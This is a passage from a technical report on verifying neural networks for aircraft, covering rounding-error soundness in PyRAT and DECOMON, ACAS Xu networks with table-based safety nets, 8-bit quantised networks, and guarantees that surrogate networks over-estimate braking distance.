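PyRAT's rounding-safe mode computes bounds that hold for the real-valued function despite rounding error. Users can switch it off to make the analysis faster. The mode works on a CPU but not on a GPU, because PyRAT's GPU analysis runs through PyTorch, which doesn't let programs control the direction of rounding. The GPU analysis still follows a mathematically sound method, but rounding may make its computed bounds slightly too tight.

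When PyRAT rewrites a network, it replaces max(a, b) with ReLU(a − b) + b. The two are equal for real numbers, but the replacement can introduce rounding error, while picking the larger of two stored numbers introduces none. Even in its rounding-safe mode, PyRAT therefore doesn't establish that its bounds cover the program that runs on the aircraft.

PyRAT's entries in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describe the tool as "maintaining floating-point soundness" but don't say whether the team switched on the rounding-safe mode. The mode was available in both years, because the team's machine had no GPU in 2025 or, according to the 2024 report, in 2024. The mode can't have covered any proof that PyRAT computed on a GPU in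 2026.

The competition also judges proofs against a floating-point execution. The organisers run the network on a counterexample in onnxruntime, a program that executes ONNX networks, and accept the counterexample if the computed output violates the property. A proof that is correct for the real-valued function could therefore, in principle, count as wrong. PyRAT had no incorrect results in the main tracks of 2025 and 2026. This is some evidence that rounding rarely matters on these benchmarks, but it can be evidence for the rounding-safe mode only if the team used that mode.

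### DECOMON and Saimple

Because DECOMON uses its backend's ordinary rounding, its bounds could be slightly too tight even for the real-valued function. With PyTorch as the backend, DECOMON can't set the rounding direction, so it would have to widen each bound to get the protection of PyRAT's rounding-safe mode. Airbus's overview of the library doesn't mention rounding or widening the bounds.

Running DECOMON in 64-bit arithmetic would make its own rounding errors much smaller, since one rounding in that format has a relative error of at most about 10⁻¹⁶. The user could then widen the final bounds to cover the remaining error, but would have to derive the margin for the whole calculation.

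The exact stage of Airobas has a similar weakness because it relies on Gurobi, a solver that works in floating-point arithmetic and accepts small violations of its constraints. Tsao and Talbot compared a Gurobi solution to a system of trigonometric equations with intervals from IBEX, a solver that rounds outwards. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside the corresponding intervals, but only by about 10⁻¹⁴, which would hardly ever affect an engineering decision. Brix and colleagues report a more serious case involving the verifier Marabou in the 2024 competition, where Gurobi could declare a problem to have no solution when counterexamples were expected. They don't establish that rounding was the cause, but if Gurobi made the same error in Airobas, Airobas would report a false proof.

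Numalis's product pages don't explain how Saimple rounds its bounds. So a customer who wants to use a "guaranteed" result as evidence would need to ask the company whether the guarantee covers rounding inside the tool, and which number format and processor it applies to.

### How often rounding changes a verdict

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can cause false proofs in two verifiers. Murray later found false certificates from a tool that calculated with exact fractions and whose own code had been formally verified. The certificates were correct for the real-valued network, but the network ran in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds its results.

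Murray studied Lipschitz-based certification. This method computes a number L that limits how fast the difference between two class scores can change. If m is the top class's lead over another class and ε is the permitted change to the input, the top class stays ahead of the other whenever

m > L·ε.

For three image classifiers trained in the normal way, Murray found false certificates for changes of roughly 0.00000004 to 0.000002. The usual values of ε for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3. At those values, a search of the more than 20,000 certified test images found no image for which rounding made the certificate false. With 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared for changes of up to about 0.009, much closer to the sizes that matter in practice.

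After Murray deliberately altered the networks' weights, however, some ordinary test images received false certificates at the usual values of ε. The networks' accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so an accuracy test would probably not have raised suspicion.

Tsao and Talbot tested PyRAT on nine problems from SAT ReLU, the competition benchmark with known answers. They gave each tool five minutes per problem and turned off the initial attacks that look for counterexamples. In its rounding-safe mode on a CPU, PyRAT solved one problem correctly and ran out of time on the other eight. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to the time spent repeatedly switching the processor's rounding direction. On a GPU, PyRAT answered three problems and got two wrong, reporting proofs of properties that had counterexamples. The competition winner, α,β-CROWN, made the same two errors on a CPU and one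 of them on a GPU.

Two wrong proofs out of three is a bad result, but it is hard to generalise from. The networks encode logical formulas and don't resemble a flight-control network, and in normal use the attacks might have found the counterexamples first. The experiment also doesn't show that rounding caused the errors, because the rounding-safe mode timed out on the two problems that the GPU version got wrong. The timeouts do suggest that a project can't count on repeating a GPU proof in the rounding-safe mode within a reasonable time.

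### What it costs to cover the running network

Murray's remedy is to calculate how far the floating-point outputs can depart from the exact ones anywhere in the region, and to require the lead to exceed that amount as well. In simplified form, the test becomes

m > L·ε + E,

where E bounds the effect of rounding on the scores. The method covers fully connected networks with ReLU and a few other activation functions that cause no rounding of their own. A second version measures part of the error by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes E smaller without giving up the guarantee. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic.

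| Test data | Real-number certificate | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

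The method lost few certificates when it included rounding error, except on the colour photographs, where the inputs are large compared with the permitted change. It lost none in 64-bit arithmetic, and in 16-bit arithmetic it certified nothing.

Murray also tested ERAN, an academic verifier that can cover floating-point execution. ERAN uses DeepPoly, which Ducoffe equates with CROWN, DECOMON's default method, so its results suggest how much DECOMON might lose with similar protection. On four of five image networks, ERAN proved robust and correctly classified between 41% and 74% of test images when it made no allowance for 32-bit rounding. In its own 32-bit mode, which makes that allowance, the share fell to 0.02% or less. The loss was much smaller on the fifth network. A small network with a few physical inputs might also lose less, but Murray didn't test one with ERAN.

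Another approach is to verify the C code that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues tried eight general software verifiers on 912 such tasks, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and adding code for the missing mathematical functions made little difference. These tools are therefore not yet a practical replacement for PyRAT or DECOMON, though they could help check individual parts of an implementation.

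### Rounding errors and safety margins

Engineers can reasonably reply that rounding errors are tiny compared with typical safety margins. An aircraft's sensors are far less precise than seven significant digits, and a stress limit should not depend on the seventh digit. Murray's results for normally trained networks support this view.

They support it less strongly for a complete verifier. The inequality m > L·ε usually overestimates how much the scores can change, so most certificates leave room for rounding errors. PyRAT with branch and bound keeps dividing a problem until it reaches a decision, so it may prove properties that hold by a very small margin. A large safety margin in the aircraft's design doesn't help if the network's proved bound is right at the limit set by the property.

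The size of the rounding errors also depends on the weights and the number format, and a proof about the real-valued function doesn't account for this. An aircraft manufacturer that trains its own network has little reason to fear deliberately altered weights, but it may have more if it buys a trained network from a supplier.

For a network with numerical outputs, an applicant can account for rounding error in an argument that a reviewer can check. Suppose the limit on an output is 1,500 and a verifier with outward rounding proves that the exact output never exceeds 1,480. If a separate analysis shows that the output on the target processor differs from the exact one by at most 0.01 throughout the region, the running network's output never exceeds 1,480.01. The separate analysis has to cover the whole region, because comparing the two versions only on test inputs would leave other inputs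 unchecked. If the verifier's bound were 1,499.995, the argument would fail because a difference of 0.01 could push the output over the limit.

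## Replacing collision-avoidance tables with networks: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones and air taxis. It belongs to the ACAS X family, the planned successor to TCAS II, which airliners use today. Once a second, ACAS Xu looks up the current situation in a large set of tables and either lets the flight continue or calls for a turn. Researchers have tried to replace the tables with small neural networks. The tables list an answer for every situation on a fine grid, so a verifier can compare the networks with a nearly complete reference, which few other applications have.

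### The tables and the networks

Six quantities describe a situation: the distance (ρ) and direction (θ) to the intruding aircraft, its heading relative to the drone's (ψ), the speeds of the two aircraft, and the time until they lose vertical separation (τ). For each combination of situation and advisory from the previous second, the tables give a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. ACAS Xu picks the one with the lowest score.

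The optimisation that produces the tables outputs hundreds of gigabytes, according to Christensen and colleagues. The horizontal table exceeds 2 GB even after its designers thinned it out by a factor of about 180, and an aircraft would need at least 4 GiB of memory to use it. A current flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 MB.

The best-known replacement consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 nodes, and five outputs, for a total of 13,305 constants. At four bytes per constant, all 45 networks take up about 2.4 MB. Pagetti's slides *CertifAI* (2023) similarly give a reduction from 4 GB to 3 MB. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) gives 150 MB for the same networks, which is hard to reconcile with the number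 of constants. The networks would fit on the GE computer at either size, but they only approximate the tables, and a wrong advisory could turn the drone towards the intruder.

### Ten properties or the whole table

Katz and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, an exact solver for ReLU networks, and used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One property requires the score of "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow. Meeting this limit doesn't guarantee that the advisory will be "clear of conflict", because another advisory could have a lower score and be selected instead.

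Damour and colleagues object that the ten properties have no explicit link to the standard for ACAS Xu, and consider them insufficient for certification. Their own requirement is the table itself, which is part of that standard. They divide the input space into boxes whose edges lie at the table's grid values, and require for each box l that

decisions_N(l) ⊆ decisions_T(l).

The left side is the set of advisories that the network N gives anywhere in the box, and the right side is the set that the table T gives for the box. In practice, Damour and colleagues use the table's advisories at the corners of the box as the right side. If all the corners have "clear of conflict", the network must give that advisory throughout the box. If some corners have "weak left" and others "strong left", the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box.

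In the version with three inputs, 87% of the boxes have a single permitted advisory, so a proof there means the network and the table agree completely. The property is weaker in the other 13%. The network may output "weak left" at the corner where the table has "strong left", and if the corners include both "strong left" and "strong right", it may turn the drone either way. Damour and colleagues write that their system's outputs are guaranteed to be exactly the same as the table's, but that claim is too strong for these mixed boxes.

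The table's behaviour between grid points also needs to be defined. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original implementations interpolate the costs. Suppose that along one edge of a box the cost of advisory A rises from 0 to 10, the cost of B falls from 10 to 0, and the cost of C stays at 4. A is best at one end and B at the other, but in the middle A and B both have a cost of 5, so interpolation selects C. A network that copied the interpolated table perfectly would therefore violate the corner rule.

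Agreement with the table is still a better basis for a safety argument than ten separate properties. Bak and Tran (2022) point out that most verification of ACAS Xu is "open-loop", meaning that it checks single decisions. Collisions depend on the "closed loop", in which each decision changes the situation for the next one. When Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop, they found an early network prototype unsafe. A network that always agreed with the table would produce the same flight paths, so it would be exactly as safe as the table.

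### Checking one box

For a box with a single permitted advisory, the verifier has to show that the advisory's cost stays below the other four costs throughout the box. It can do this by bounding the four differences, as PyRAT does with its extra final layer.

Mixed boxes are harder. Suppose A and B are permitted and C is not, and over a box with one input x from 0 to 1 the costs are

A = x, B = 1 − x, C = 0.7.

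At every point, A or B has a cost of 0.5 or less, so the network never chooses C and the property holds. But neither A nor B beats C everywhere, because A's cost exceeds 0.7 when x is above 0.7 and B's does when x is below 0.3. A verifier that looks for one permitted advisory that always beats C therefore returns "unknown". Splitting the box at x = 0.5 lets it prove the property, because A beats C throughout the left half and B does throughout the right.

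### A network with a table as backup

Damour and colleagues don't require the network to pass in every box. They combine it with a part of the original table, which they call a safety net:

1. Train the networks on every entry in the table.
2. Divide the input space into boxes at the table's grid values.
3. Run a verifier on each box.
4. Store the table entries for every box where the proof fails.
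5. In flight, check whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table entries. Otherwise, use the network.

Damour and colleagues encourage the networks to memorise the table, because it contains all the data there is. This means training and evaluating on the same data, which is normally a mistake because it hides how a network performs on new inputs. According to Christensen and colleagues, the two designs they selected agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of entries.

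These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a network that always answered "clear of conflict" would match 95% of the table's advisories when the intruder is more than 10,000 feet away. Below 5,000 feet, "clear of conflict" accounts for only 15% of advisories, "strong left" for 38% and "strong right" for 36%. The box-by-box check shows that the networks become less accurate as the intruder gets closer, when errors are most dangerous, a drop that an average over all entries hides.

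The design also makes an incomplete verifier much more useful. If the verifier returns "unknown" for a box where the network is correct, the aircraft stores a few table entries it doesn't need. A false proof is still just as serious, because the aircraft then has no table entries for a box where the network may be wrong.

### How much of the space the verifiers proved

Damour and colleagues first simplified the problem by setting τ to zero and fixing the drone's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, which left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. They argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, since the decisions are similar if an aircraft flies more slowly. This argument isn't a proof, so it doesn't cover other speeds with the same certainty.

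They ran DeepPoly on every box and passed the undecided ones to two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet. For each of three network designs, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes and the exact solvers took between 48 and 63 hours. DeepPoly quickly proved boxes where one advisory had a clearly lower score than the others. Most of the boxes left for the solvers were in areas where ACAS Xu orders a turn. DECOMON, whose default method Ducoffe equates with DeepPoly, could in principle do the fast first pass.

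Pagetti, who also worked on the 2021 study, later reported results for the simplified problem and for one with all five inputs, which has about 36.8 million boxes. The rows of results appear to be for networks the researchers trained in different ways.

| Pagetti's label | Time, 3 inputs | Boxes proved | Time, 5 inputs | Boxes proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex NN | 5 days | 84% | over a year | not reported |
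| adversarial | 17 hours | 94% | 29 days | 93.4% |
| Corner | 32 hours | 90% | over a month | not reported |
| deellip | 26 minutes | 92% | 3 days | 92.9% |

The network labelled "deellip" was by far the fastest to verify. The label presumably refers to deel-lip, a library for training networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate, which makes them easier to bound. With five inputs, this network took about a tenth as long to verify as the "adversarial" one, and the share of boxes proved was only half a percentage point lower. As with CEA's image networks in Confiance.ai, the training method strongly affected what could be proved.

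Moving from three inputs to five multiplies the number of boxes by 121, which is consistent with 11 intervals for each of the two speeds. Damour and colleagues store a box as its lowest and highest corners, which takes 24 bytes for three inputs and would take 40 for five. The "deellip" network leaves about 2.6 million boxes unproved, so their corners alone would need about 104 MB, far more than the 2.4 MB of the original 45 networks. That would still fit in 512 MB, but it doesn't include the table entries. Each additional percentage point of proved boxes would save almost 15 MB, so a better verifier or a better-trained network would reduce the memory needed on the aircraft.

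### The certification argument

Damour and colleagues put their evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the reasoning and documents supporting it. The complete case has about 120 elements and addresses the objectives of ARP4754A, the aviation standard for developing whole systems. Its central argument is that authorities have already accepted the table as a reference, so a system that provably follows the table meets its functional requirements.

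The case also includes possible objections, one of which is that agreement with standardised data may not be enough to show that a machine-learning system is safe. In response, Damour and colleagues developed simulation tests that compare how the network-based system and the original table behave in whole encounters.

The argument also partly provides the traceability that SAE International and EUROCAE find missing in trained networks. The hybrid design connects the network's behaviour in each box to a requirement that someone can look up, though it doesn't make individual constants traceable.

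In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues developed the argument further using the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983. They note that their paper freely interprets an unfinished standard, and that parts of the argument may have to change to fit the final version.

### From the trained network to the code on board

The proofs apply to a trained network, but the aircraft runs compiled code. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, by Valot, Fabre and colleagues, both ED-324 and EASA's concept paper include objectives for confirming that the model still performs as trained in the target environment.

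One approach is to generate plain C code directly from the trained network. Pagetti describes ACETONE, a program that does this and produces code whose longest possible running time engineers can calculate. For one ACAS Xu network, a timing analysis gave an upper limit of 6.1 million processor cycles, or 0.06 seconds at 100 million cycles per second, well within the one second available for a decision. The code's outputs differed from the training software's by about 0.000001.

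That difference was measured on particular inputs, so an applicant would still need to bound the rounding error for every input in each box.

Airbus and CEA instead verified networks that already used 8-bit integers. Lemesle and colleagues report that PyRAT checked these networks using the property and the hybrid design from the 2021 study. Airbus could then build a system that uses a network wherever PyRAT has validated the operational design domain, and the lookup tables elsewhere. *A study of an ACAS-Xu exact implementation using ED-324/ARP6983* (Gabreau, Teulières and colleagues, 2024) describes the corresponding certification approach.

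### Verifying 8-bit networks

An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, usually from −128 to 127. A quantised network uses such an integer q to represent the real number

r = s(q − z),

where s is the scale, or step size, and z is the integer that stands for zero. If s is 0.1 and z is 0, the integer 25 represents 2.5, and the next larger number the network can represent is 2.6.

The networks in the Airbus study use an operation called QGemm, a matrix multiplication for quantised numbers. For each node, it multiplies integer inputs aᵢ by integer weights wᵢ and adds up the results:

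S = Σᵢ (aᵢ − zₐ)(wᵢ − z_w) + c,

where c is the node's constant term. It then converts S back to 8 bits:

q = clamp(round(m·S) + z),

where m combines the scales of the inputs, weights and output, and "clamp" replaces anything below −128 with −128 and anything above 127 with 127.

In a layer with 50 inputs, each product is at most 255 × 255, so their sum is at most about 3.3 million. A 32-bit integer can hold numbers up to about 2.1 billion, so it can easily hold the exact sum.

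The conversion back to 8 bits is the difficult part for a verifier. The clamp can be written with two ReLUs,

clamp(x) = −128 + ReLU(x + 128) − ReLU(x − 127),

so existing rules are enough for it. Rounding is a staircase, and it needs a rule of its own. Lemesle and colleagues added new abstractions for the mixture of integers and floating-point numbers in these networks. Their general rule for converting a number to an integer type distinguishes two cases. If the whole incoming range lies on one step of the staircase, the output is a constant. Otherwise, the zonotope gets a new noise symbol. For rounding to the nearest integer, the rule

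y = x + 0.5e, with e in [−1, 1],

is safe because rounding moves a number by at most half a step.

For x between 0.4 and 0.6, this rule gives y a range from −0.1 to 1.1, although the only possible results are 0 and 1. A box gives [0, 1], since rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so intersecting the two domains is also useful here. But each rounded node can add half a step of uncertainty, and the next layer multiplies these uncertainties and adds them up.

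Branch and bound is also less effective on quantised networks. Once PyRAT has fixed the state of every ReLU in an ordinary network, only an affine function remains. In a quantised network, the rounding staircases also remain, each with up to 256 steps. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) note in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problem for real-valued ReLU networks, and probably harder. This difficulty is tolerable in the hybrid design, which uses the table for boxes that PyRAT can't decide. PyRAT also split the inputs to prove more of the domain, but Lemesle and colleagues do not report the final share it proved.

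In return, a proof about the quantised network can apply directly to the code, provided that the code performs the same integer operations. Reviewers can compare intermediate results bit for bit instead of allowing a tolerance. The network and the code must also round the same way. If m·S is 12.5, for example, one common rule gives 12 and another gives 13. A processor that replaces the multiplication by m with integer operations could also produce a result that is off by one step.

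Lemesle and colleagues do not list which objectives of the draft standard the Airbus study addressed, but Pagetti's outline of the standard indicates where the study's evidence belongs. The outline begins with defining the operational design domain, managing data and designing the model, followed by "model verification and mitigation means" and then verification of the implemented model. PyRAT's proofs belong to model verification, and the table is the mitigation. Because the proofs concern the 8-bit version, they can also support verification of the implementation, together with evidence that the code matches the network PyRAT analysed.

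### A safety net without a verifier

Christensen and colleagues (2026) do without a verifier by running the network at every point of a fixed grid and storing the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. They applied this method to two simplified open-source systems: HCAS, which gives horizontal advisories like those of ACAS Xu, and VCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
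|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |

The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes. Networks also worked better when trained to pick the best advisory than to estimate the value of every advisory. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, which Christensen and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in the networks' design. These choices affect only the resources the system needs, because the stored corrections make up for every error on the grid, even with a poor network.

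One decision takes about 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS on the workstation's processor, so checking all 2.2 million HCAS points takes less than a minute and checking all 36.5 million VCAS points takes about half an hour. This is fast enough that an applicant could repeat the check on the aircraft's own processor, even if that processor is a hundred times slower. The result would then include the rounding of the aircraft's processor.

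The evidence for memory savings is weaker than the paper suggests. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB table for ACAS X, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than ACAS X. Their safety nets return only an advisory, and a plain list storing each grid point's advisory in one byte would take 2.05 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. Both lists are smaller than the corresponding safety nets and give the same answers on the grid. For HCAS, the networks alone are larger than the list. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list but larger than a list that packed two advisories into each byte.

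Compression could matter more for the full system. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, about four orders of magnitude more than an HCAS network has to learn. They warn that a production version would be considerably larger than theirs and that the sizes they report aren't an estimate for certified ACAS X. It is still unknown whether a safety net for the full problem would fit in an aircraft's memory.

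The grid also limits what "100% correct" means, because in flight the system replaces the actual situation with the nearest grid point. The HCAS grid divides directions into steps of 9 degrees, so this can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees, or almost 400 feet sideways at a distance of 5,000 feet. The original tables interpolate between grid points, so the two systems can give different advisories there. The boxes of Damour and colleagues cover the space between the points, but their requirement on mixed boxes is looser.

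Christensen and colleagues nevertheless argue that their method meets several EASA objectives by design. One requires quantified bounds on generalisation to new data. Statistical bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks, but checking every possible input leaves no new data to generalise to. This holds only because the system reduces every situation to a grid point. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 splits the objective into a bound before training and a check afterwards, and the exhaustive check satisfies only the second.

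The method therefore applies where a trusted table exists, the grid is small enough to check completely, and replacing a situation with its nearest grid point is acceptable. To show that this replacement is acceptable, an applicant would need evidence about whole encounters, because agreement at the grid points can't establish it.

### Networks without a reference table

The hybrid design uses the table as training data, as the requirement for every box and as the backup in flight. Most networks proposed for aircraft have nothing comparable. In vision-based landing, for instance, a network finds the runway in a camera image so that the aircraft can work out its position, but no table lists the correct answer for every possible image.

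A landing system could still have a backup, such as another navigation method, but it would have to decide when to switch. ACAS Xu only has to look up whether the situation is in a box that failed before the flight. Without such a list of boxes, the aircraft needs a monitor that estimates during the flight whether the network can be trusted. Pagetti warns that many monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data, which is not the same as finding the network's errors. Such a monitor can flag an unusual image that the network reads correctly and miss an error on an ordinary one.

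Networks with a few physical inputs are in a better position even without a table. Engineers can write properties by hand, as Katz and colleagues did for ACAS Xu and Technip Energies did for mooring lines. They could also divide the input space into boxes and switch to a simpler, trusted method wherever the proof fails. The guarantee would cover only the properties they listed. For ACAS Xu, the table supplies a requirement for each of 36.8 million boxes, too many to write by hand.

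Networks that replace slow engineering calculations fall in between. Engineers can run the original calculation to find the right answer for any single input, but they can't run it for every input, and a finite set of results does not determine what the network should output for the inputs in the gaps.

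## Checking Airbus networks that replace slower engineering calculations

Aircraft manufacturers have detailed computer models that calculate, for example, how far an aircraft rolls before it stops or how much stress a load puts on its structure. Authorities may have validated such a reference model, but it often needs too much memory or time to run on board. Engineers can instead use the model's results to train a surrogate network that gives nearly the same answers much faster. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) names braking distance and structural loads as two calculations that surrogates could perform on board.

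### A one-sided requirement

A system that warns pilots of a runway overrun compares the distance the aircraft needs with the runway available. If a surrogate predicts too long a distance, the crew may abandon a landing that would have been safe. If it predicts too short a distance, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. The surrogate must therefore never predict a shorter distance than the reference model. For a network N, a reference f and an input domain D, this means

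N(x) ≥ f(x) for every x in D.

Ordinary training doesn't achieve this. Ducoffe used the usual loss, mean squared error, to train a network on 544,000 results from a braking model. This loss penalises over-estimates and under-estimates equally. The network was accurate, but it under-estimated the distance in about 55% of test cases. A loss that penalised under-estimates more heavily only reduced this to 53%.

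A verifier alone can't check the requirement, because the limit on the output is f(x), which changes with the input and is computed by a separate program. PyRAT and DECOMON have no rules for analysing that program. Airbus researchers have dealt with this either by settling for a high probability that the requirement holds or by assuming something about the shape of f.

### Shifting the predictions upwards

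Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020), in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, chose the first way. They call a surrogate safe at level 1 − ε if

P(N(X) < f(X)) ≤ ε,

where X is an input drawn at random from a stated distribution. To estimate this probability, they count the under-estimates in a random sample. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then bounds the true probability by the observed share plus a small remainder. The bound can fail if the sample happens to be very unrepresentative, and the user chooses how small the chance of this, δ, should be.

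A surrogate that under-estimates half the time is useless even with a tight bound, so the researchers add a constant to all its predictions. If its errors on a sample of three points are +3, −4 and −9 metres, adding 9 metres removes every under-estimate in that sample. But choosing the constant from a sample fits the surrogate to that sample, so the ordinary bound can't then be used on it. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta therefore proved a bound that holds for all possible constants at once, including one chosen after seeing the sample.

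They calibrated the shift on 181,000 further results. For δ = 10⁻⁹, the probability of an under-estimate is at most 0.0004. On a separate test set of 181,000, at most one result was an under-estimate, a share of no more than 0.00001. The proved bound is much higher mainly because the sample is limited. Even with a shift fixed in advance and no under-estimates in n samples, the bound would be about ln(1/δ)/n, which is 0.00011 here.

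The shift makes the surrogate less accurate. It raised the mean squared error from between 5 and 6 to 112 and 142 for the networks trained with the two losses above. A single large under-estimate in the calibration set is enough to raise every prediction, so the researchers designed a third loss that includes an estimate of the shift. With this loss, the mean squared error after shifting was 94. Its square root, a measure of the typical error, grew from a little over 2 to almost 10.

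The method assumes nothing about the network or the reference model, but the guarantee depends on the distribution of the inputs. Ducoffe warns that this matters when the distribution is uniform over a chosen domain, since certification authorities require a domain larger than the real operating conditions. If landings on wet, sloping runways make up 0.1% of the domain, a network with a 0.0004 probability of under-estimating over the whole domain could still under-estimate for 40% of those landings.

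### Bounding the network and the reference together

The deterministic method assumes that the reference model is monotone: if an input such as speed rises and the others stay the same, the braking distance does not fall. An input that shortens the distance fits the same scheme with its sign reversed. For a box whose lowest corner is a and highest corner is b, it follows that f(a) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b) everywhere inside. DECOMON supplies bounds L and U on the network over the same box, so the prediction error satisfies

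L − f(b) ≤ N(x) − f(x) ≤ U − f(a).

If the boxes cover the domain and L is at least f(b) in every box, the network never under-estimates. Unlike the statistical bound, this guarantee holds for every input, however rare. The check requires only two runs of the reference model per box, and the network itself need not be monotone.

To pass the check, a network has to over-estimate the reference calculation. For example, an aircraft that brakes at 2 metres per second squared from a speed v needs v²/4 metres to stop. Over a box from 60 to 62 metres per second, the distance rises from 900 to 961 metres. The network has to predict at least 961 metres throughout the box, even at 60 metres per second, where 900 would be right, so a network that matched the reference exactly would fail. Halving the width of the box reduces the necessary over-estimate at its lower end from 61 metres to about 30.

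Ducoffe splits a box further when DECOMON's bounds on the network are too loose. The extra splitting needs no new runs of the reference, but it leaves f(b) unchanged, so it can't remove the over-estimate that comes from the original grid. Ducoffe plots the resulting error bounds for a highly conservative braking network but gives no figures for the margin. The bounds can help engineers make such a network less conservative. For instance, if L − f(b) were at least 20 metres in every box, they could subtract 20 metres from all predictions and keep the guarantee.

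Linear relaxation also suits the activation functions involved. According to Ducoffe, implementations in SCADE, an environment for developing embedded software, commonly use the S-shaped softsign function, which few complete verifiers support. Ducoffe has published notebooks that let outsiders try landing-distance estimation on open data for the Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft.

### A guarantee from the network's construction

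Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, make the same assumption about the reference but do without a verifier. They allow only weights that are zero or positive and an activation function that never decreases, so the network can't decrease either. They then train it until N(a) ≥ f(b) for every box. For any x in the box,

N(x) ≥ N(a) ≥ f(b) ≥ f(x).

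Checking this requires running the network once per box. The guarantee therefore relies on a short proof and a finite list of comparisons, which are much easier to review than a verifier's code.

The test case was an aircraft simulation with six inputs. Its output decides whether the aircraft triggers an action, and an over-estimate only makes the aircraft trigger it less often. The simulation produced 150,000 results on a grid and as many at random points, half of which served as test data.

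| Network | Typical error (root mean square) | Over-estimates in the test | Guaranteed for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 65.1% | no |
| Ordinary, trained on the results plus 300 | 302.6 | 100% | no |
| Monotone, one box per grid point | 309.3 | 100% | yes |
| Monotone, 110,000 boxes adapted to the data | 445.7 | not reported | yes |

Gauffriau and colleagues call the results acceptable for the application, although the guaranteed network's typical error is 94 times that of the ordinary network. They don't give the output's unit or usual size, so readers can't tell how serious an error of 309 is.

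Most of the error comes from the grid. The network must already exceed f(b) at a, and the difference f(b) − f(a) averages 262.7. With six inputs, 150,000 points allow only about seven values per input. Halving every interval would take 64 times as many simulation runs, or 9.6 million. A DECOMON proof on the same grid would have the same gap, because it uses the same values f(b). The shifted networks lost much less accuracy, but on different data and with a weaker guarantee.

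A network that always over-estimates braking distance can still predict a shorter distance when conditions get worse. In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) check for this with a mixed-integer linear programme, and expect that future regulations may make such a proof mandatory. Their algorithm calculates lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where the network is not monotone, and narrows the gap between them as it runs. It can handle inputs with only a few possible values, such as whether a brake works. According to Ducoffe's 2022 slides, the braking case took under ten hours on a laptop.

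### Urban's analysis of a landing decision

Caterina Urban, a researcher at the French institute Inria, applies abstract interpretation to networks that estimate braking distance. Her paper *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* uses a toy network with twelve hidden nodes. The network computes a braking distance from weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope, subtracts it from the runway length, and outputs a recommendation to the crew to land or go around.

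The first property is that the network always advises landing on a runway of length 2,500 when the six scaled inputs lie between −1 and 1. It holds if the score for landing is always higher than the score for going around.

| Abstract domain | Computed range of the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | −6,171 to 5,000 | unknown |
| Symbolic | −6,171 to 5,000 | unknown |
| DeepPoly | −1,425 to 9,072 | unknown |
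| Symbolic and DeepPoly together | 670 to 5,000 | true |

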